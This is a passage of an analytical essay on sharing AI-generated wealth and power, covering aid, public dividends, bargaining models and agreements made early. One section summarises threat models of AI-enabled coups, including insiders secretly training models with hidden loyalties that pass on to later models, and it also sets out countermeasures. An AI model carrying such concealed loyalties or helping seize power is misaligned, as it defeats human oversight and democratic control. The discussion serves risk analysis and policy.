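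Aid is closer to generosity, although governments also use it to win allies, and the figures include money donors spend at home on refugees. In 1970, the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income, which donors as a group have never reached. Their income per person has more than tripled since 1960, but they give a smaller share of their income than they did then. The share fell partly because less generous countries joined the group, but it also fell sharply in the United States, which was a donor throughout.

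Aid did grow in absolute terms. If a donor's income per person triples while the share of income it gives falls from 0.5 to 0.33 percent, it still gives about twice as much per citizen. A few countries, including Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark, have been much more generous than the rest, and these four each gave at least 0.7 percent in 2024. The United States has a higher income per person than Sweden or Denmark but gave less than a third of the share that either did, so income doesn't determine how much a rich country gives.

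Aid has also proved easy to cut. It fell by about 7 percent in 2024, and in mid-2025 the OECD forecast a further drop of 9 to 17 percent for that year. The United States closed its main aid agency in July 2025, and France and Germany also planned reductions. Britain decided to cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. These countries were still rich, but their governments had tight budgets and other priorities, and the people who lost the aid could not vote against them.

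This is poor evidence that states become more generous as they grow richer, but under AI-driven abundance they might not need to be more generous to end extreme poverty. If donors' incomes rose a thousandfold and they still gave 0.33 percent of that income, aid would exceed $200 trillion a year, nearly twice what the whole world produces today. This assumes that they would keep giving that share when they no longer needed poor countries as allies, suppliers or customers.

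A constant share has a different effect when governments spend it on weapons than on aid. A thousand times as much aid can feed and house a thousand times as many people, but a country that buys a thousand times as many weapons is no safer if its rival does the same.

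## What the cases imply for power and government after the transition

If a few people control the AI that produces nearly everything, they will need a reason to share the money or the control. In the earlier cases, people with wealth had several. Norwegian and Alaskan politicians shared oil money with voters who could remove them. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had reason to fear another. Colombian coffee growers paid more when prices were high because they needed people to pick the crop. Spanish students promised part of a prize to charity because they wanted to. If AI makes rebellions easy to suppress and workers unnecessary, elections and generosity will be the only reasons left to share.

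People can share in the income without having the power to decide whether it continues. Most Kuwaiti citizens still have the money but lost their parliament in 2024. Power is the better protection, since people who have it can vote themselves an income, while people who have only an income depend on whoever pays it. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the loss of power, because people could stay alive and comfortable through considerable turmoil. But they still think people should worry about any arrangement that leaves them powerless, since human greed has no natural limit.

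Elections protect only those who can vote in them. When rich countries cut foreign aid in 2025, the people who lost it had no vote there. If most AI wealth ends up in two or three countries, the rest of humanity will be in the same position, even if those countries remain democratic.

### Public funds and widely held shares

One way to share AI income is to make everybody an owner. Drago and Laine want governments to be ready to set up a public fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. People would then gain from automation whether or not they had a job.

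The United States has begun to do something similar on a tiny scale. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump account" for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track American shares. This costs about $3.6 billion a year. If the shares gain 5 percent a year after inflation, a child will have about $2,400 at 18.

Replacing wages would take much more money. A fund that paid out 3 percent of its value each year, as Norway's guideline allows, would need about $227 trillion to give 340 million Americans $20,000 each. That is far more than all listed American companies are worth, so a government could build such a fund only out of the growth that AI brings. It would have to buy the shares with taxpayers' money or take them without compensation, which may lead investors to build their next data centre somewhere else.

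Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who owns what at the start. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to those who can use them best, and hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. However, trade helps only people who have something to offer. Rockefeller's contemporaries could sell their labor, but someone whose labor AI has made worthless would have to rely on redistribution, which Goldstein and Salib also support.

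The Finnish experiment is the most encouraging evidence for public payments, because an unconditional payment from the state made unemployed people more likely to vote. Kuwait's payments, by contrast, did not save its parliament. Drago and Laine themselves raise the most serious objection to relying on a fund. They expect institutional solutions alone to be unstable, because AI would weaken the government's reasons to care about people while the government was still setting up those institutions.

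### The same income paid in three ways

How safe people's income is depends partly on its legal form. In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, almost none of whom can earn a living, sharing $200 billion a year of AI income equally would give each adult $20,000. The government could pay this as a grant it can withdraw, pay it as a dividend the constitution protects, or give people shares in the AI companies.

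| | Revocable grant | Constitutional dividend | Owned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Taxes on AI companies, through the yearly budget | A public fund that owns part of the companies | The companies themselves |
| Who can cut off one person | An official who strikes her off the list | An official who can defy the courts | A government that freezes her account, or she herself by selling |
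| Who can cut off everyone | A simple majority in parliament | Anyone able to amend the constitution or ignore it | Directors who stop paying dividends, or a government that seizes the shares |
| How she can fight back | Vote and protest | Vote, protest and sue | Vote, protest, sue and vote at shareholder meetings |

Suppose a new government wants half the money for its army. If people receive grants, it can pass a budget that cuts everyone's payment to $10,000. It can also punish a single critic by declaring her ineligible, much as Kuwait can end a person's benefits by revoking her citizenship.

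A government that wants to cut a constitutional dividend first has to change the constitution, a protection that Alaska's dividend lacked. But a constitution doesn't always stop a determined majority. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party turned about 53 percent of the vote into two thirds of the seats in 2010 and wrote a new constitution the next year. The protection also depends on the wording. If the constitution guarantees each person only an equal part of whatever the fund pays out, the government can still divert the companies' profits before they reach the fund.

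If people own shares, the government could stop their payments only by taxing or seizing private property, but the companies' directors could stop them too. Suppose citizens own 60 percent of the shares, with one vote each, and the founders own 40 percent, with ten votes each. The founders then have 87 percent of the votes, so they can cancel the dividend and spend all the profits on more data centres, even if every citizen votes against it.

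People can also sell their shares. If 5 percent of the remaining owners sold out each year, only about a fifth of the original owners would still have shares after 30 years, and children born in the meantime would have none unless someone gave them some. In 1992, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for cash, and within a few years a handful of businessmen controlled the most valuable companies. Drago and Laine cite these oligarchs as a warning about sudden economic change. They add that Vladimir Putin eventually freed himself from the oligarchs, so their wealth did not guarantee them power over the state.

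The country would do best to combine the three forms of payment. Nobody could then cut off all of the income without winning over parliament, the courts and the companies' directors. The combination would still fail if one group controlled the police and the army, because all three forms depend on somebody enforcing the law.

### Keeping people needed

Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful than rely on payments. They want engineers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that companies and governments still have a selfish reason to invest in people. Later, when few people can compete with AI, each person would have an AI system closely aligned with her that drew on her judgment and local knowledge. The system would earn money for her, and the state would tax her income, so the state would still depend on her. They also want laws to stop AI systems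 from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

In April 2025, they gave the example of Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge. Its maker was then the fastest-growing AI start-up. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, has since bought it. A tool can make individual workers more productive and still add to the power of a large AI company.

There may also be less time than they hoped. They cited a trend on which it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80 percent accuracy. With the length of tasks doubling every seven months, AI would have reached day-long tasks in about 2029. By late 2026, the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

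Keeping people in their jobs also costs money once AI can do the work better. In one of Drago and Laine's examples, an AI system outperforms a junior analyst for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the analyst costs. A firm that keeps the analyst pays at least $40,000 a year more than competitors that use the AI instead. Drago and Laine admit that helping people to work alongside AI is not an "infinitely durable fix". They want it to give people time to acquire a stake in the AI economy and organise politically.

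Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to show why being needed may not protect people for long. The model describes a bargain between humans and AI, but if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. Suppose AI makes resources *s* times as productive in people's hands. People then need a share of 1/*s* of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Let θ be the fraction of output that the owners would keep if everyone else stopped cooperating. The owners would give up at most 1 − θ to prevent that. If people can do their work on the share they need, a deal can leave both sides better off only when

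1/*s* < 1 − θ.

If *s* is 10, people need a tenth of the resources. If the owners would lose half their output without these people, any deal that gives the people between 10 and 50 percent benefits both sides. No deal benefits both sides if the owners would lose only 5 percent, because that is less than people need.

Greater abundance leaves room for a good deal even when people contribute little. If *s* is 1,000, they need only 0.1 percent of output. But if the owners would lose nothing without people's contribution, people's only leverage is the damage they could do. That damage would have to reduce the owners' output by more than the share people need, and Mohseni expects it to shrink relative to output as AI becomes more capable. Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks failed. That could be less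 than they have now if the owners can take their land and energy.

Violence in Colombia's coffee regions fell when people's work was worth more, which supports Drago and Laine's argument. Kuwait's foreign workers, however, have little influence even though they are needed as a group, because each of them is easy to replace. If AI can replace almost any worker cheaply, many people could be in the same position even while some human work is still necessary.

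A country could reserve for people only the jobs that matter most for power. It could automate its farms and offices but require human soldiers, police officers and judges. This might cost far less than protecting every job, and a ruler would still need many people's consent to use force.

### Checks on seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways someone could use AI to seize power without that consent. A head of state could deploy AI soldiers and officials built to obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to the models they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

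Needing many people makes a coup harder to carry out, because any of them could expose it. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With only 20 people, the chance is 82 percent. Replacing the other 980 with copies of one AI model doesn't restore this protection, because the copies have the same training and would probably all obey or all refuse. Whether the coup succeeds then depends largely on who trained the model.

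The paper therefore recommends that AI developers and governments agree on rules under which AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Outside auditors would look for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems. Anthropic has adopted such a rule. The constitution it published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude, forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Claude's refusal is meant to work like a soldier's refusal to fire on a peaceful crowd.

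Such a rule has drawbacks. If two politicians both claim to have won a presidential election, an army that depends on AI needs the system to identify the rightful winner, and a mistake could help the loser. Sharing powerful systems with more organisations also gives spies more places to steal them from. And the company that trains a model to refuse orders can also remove that training, so outsiders must be able to check the model and stop the company from changing it.

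The record of rich democracies gives these checks some support. These democracies have almost never ended in a sudden coup, probably in part because a coup needs so many people's help. But the checks would miss what happened in Hungary, where Orbán's government weakened the courts and the press through laws and budgets. It never gave an order that a soldier, or an AI system, would clearly have had to refuse.

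### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to all of society. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if nobody tries to take it from them. Institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, and partly because they have needed people to work, think and make decisions for them. This need disappears as AI takes over those tasks.

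In the economy, people who lose their wages to AI buy less, so companies respond less to what those people want. In culture, AI makes a growing share of what people read and watch. A culture that left its members unable to work used to die out, but it could survive if AI did the work. In government, officials rely on AI to write laws and explain what existing laws mean, until hardly anyone can challenge the results.

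Each change makes the others easier. A company that grows richer through automation can pay for more lobbying, and a government that depends on its taxes is more likely to listen. Each step may also be reasonable for the person who takes it. A mayor who lets AI handle building permits gives residents faster answers, and the next town's mayor comes under pressure to do the same. Through a series of such decisions, people could stop running towns without ever having voted on whether they should.

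*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that this would not leave all humans powerless unless AI systems also pursued goals that people didn't give them. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If it does earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

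This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power. But according to the essay, the same process could still leave power with a small number of owners and officials, without anybody breaking a law. It hardly matters to people outside that group whether a few dozen people are in control or nobody is.

The essay also suggests that people could deal with these problems as they arose, because the change would be slow enough to notice. But the first workers to lose their jobs would want action while most people still felt secure. By the time a majority agreed with them, it would have lost much of its own leverage.

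Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, in which every reaction makes the problem worse. He thinks people would fight back much sooner. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls the upheaval that could follow from merely expecting very advanced AI a "social singularity".

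He is probably right that there would be conflict, but the conflict might not return power to the public. In Western Europe, two years of Chinese import competition were enough to increase support for strong leaders. A frightened public could hand power to one person faster than companies and officials would have gradually taken it.

### Agreements made before anyone leads

Companies and countries may be more willing to share while they don't know who will win. Suppose two countries are equally likely to lead in AI, and the leader would get 99 percent of the gains and the other 1 percent. If utility is the natural logarithm of a country's percentage share, an agreement to split the gains evenly is worth ln(50), or 3.9, to each, while taking its chances is worth half of ln(99), or 2.3. In this example, a country stops wanting the agreement once it puts its chance of leading above about 85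 percent, because taking its chances is then worth more than 3.9.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before AI speeds up research. They also want democratic countries to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry among themselves, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. If one country had most of the data centres and another made the machines that produce chips, each could punish the other for breaking an agreement. This would cost more than building everything in the cheapest place and would do little to reassure China.

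OpenAI made a promise of this kind on its own in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and committed anything above that to its non-profit parent. If a $10 million stake had grown to $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received $4 billion. Drago and Laine pointed out in April 2025 that the company was already trying to remove such limits. That October, OpenAI replaced them with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company. The non-profit is also due to get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but it no longer has a right to everything above a fixed return.

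The promise therefore changed before most of the money had arrived. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did win some concessions from OpenAI because they had legal power over its non-profit. It therefore helps if changes require consent from somebody outside the company. Nobody has that authority between countries, and Mohseni repeats Fearon's warning that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

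Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. An audit can show how much an AI company earned from sales, but not how much it gained by keeping its best system for its own use. Inspectors would have to count chips and check what those chips were running. Drago and Laine suggest AI auditors could help, because both sides could agree on a program that examines secret data and reveals only whether the other side complied. These auditors would have to be reliable before anyone had a decisive lead.

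Drexler's argument supports early agreements, since he expects leaders to share if they can see the whole expansion coming. Alaska's oil fund also supports them, because Alaskans set it up in 1976, the year before the pipeline opened and most of the money began to arrive. The outbreak of war in 1914 is the main case against them, since Russia could not make a believable promise.

### Why rich people may still want different things

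Even if an agreement held and everybody became rich, people might not want the same future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that today's agreement on goods such as health and wealth is misleading, because these goods help people pursue almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and there they may disagree completely. In its analogy, two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

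Some argue that wealth would make people more generous even if their values stayed the same. Suppose a woman's utility is the logarithm of the dollars she spends on herself plus one millionth of the dollars she gives to others. Spending on herself adds more utility than giving until she has spent $1 million, and giving adds more after that. She therefore gives away none of a $100,000 income, half of a $2 million income and 99 percent of a $100 million income.

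The arithmetic is the same if she cares about statues of herself instead of about other people. Forethought objects that the wants that are hardest to satisfy need not be generous. Some people might want to collect ever more galaxies, or to have more monuments than a rival. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Forethought treats this as only weak evidence, and some billionaires may be planning to give more when they die.

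People with different values can still gain by trading. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Similarly, most people might want a pleasant society in our galaxy, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. A minority that cares about the welfare of AI systems could also offer everyone else something in return for treating those systems well, if treating them well takes few resources.

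Trade helps much less when both sides want all of the same resources for incompatible purposes. If two religions each want every temple to honour their own god, neither can offer the other much. People who differ only on which god the temples should honour may have less to trade than people who seem to have nothing in common.

Threats could make matters worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. He loses whether he pays or she carries out the threat. Forethought expects advanced AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would help honest traders. But it doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

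Forethought also gives a reason to bargain early. While people are still fairly poor, someone with modest wants may be satisfied by a good income and leave the distant galaxies to others. Once she has everything money can easily buy, she may be left with only the wants that no amount of resources can satisfy, and she will bargain harder for every additional galaxy.

Minorities can trade only if they have something to trade and the law allows it. A majority might ban something it has no use for, even though a minority values it more than anything else. If only a few people hold power, most people's values won't count in the bargaining. Someone who lives on a grant the government can withdraw at any time has little to offer and may be afraid to ask for anything.
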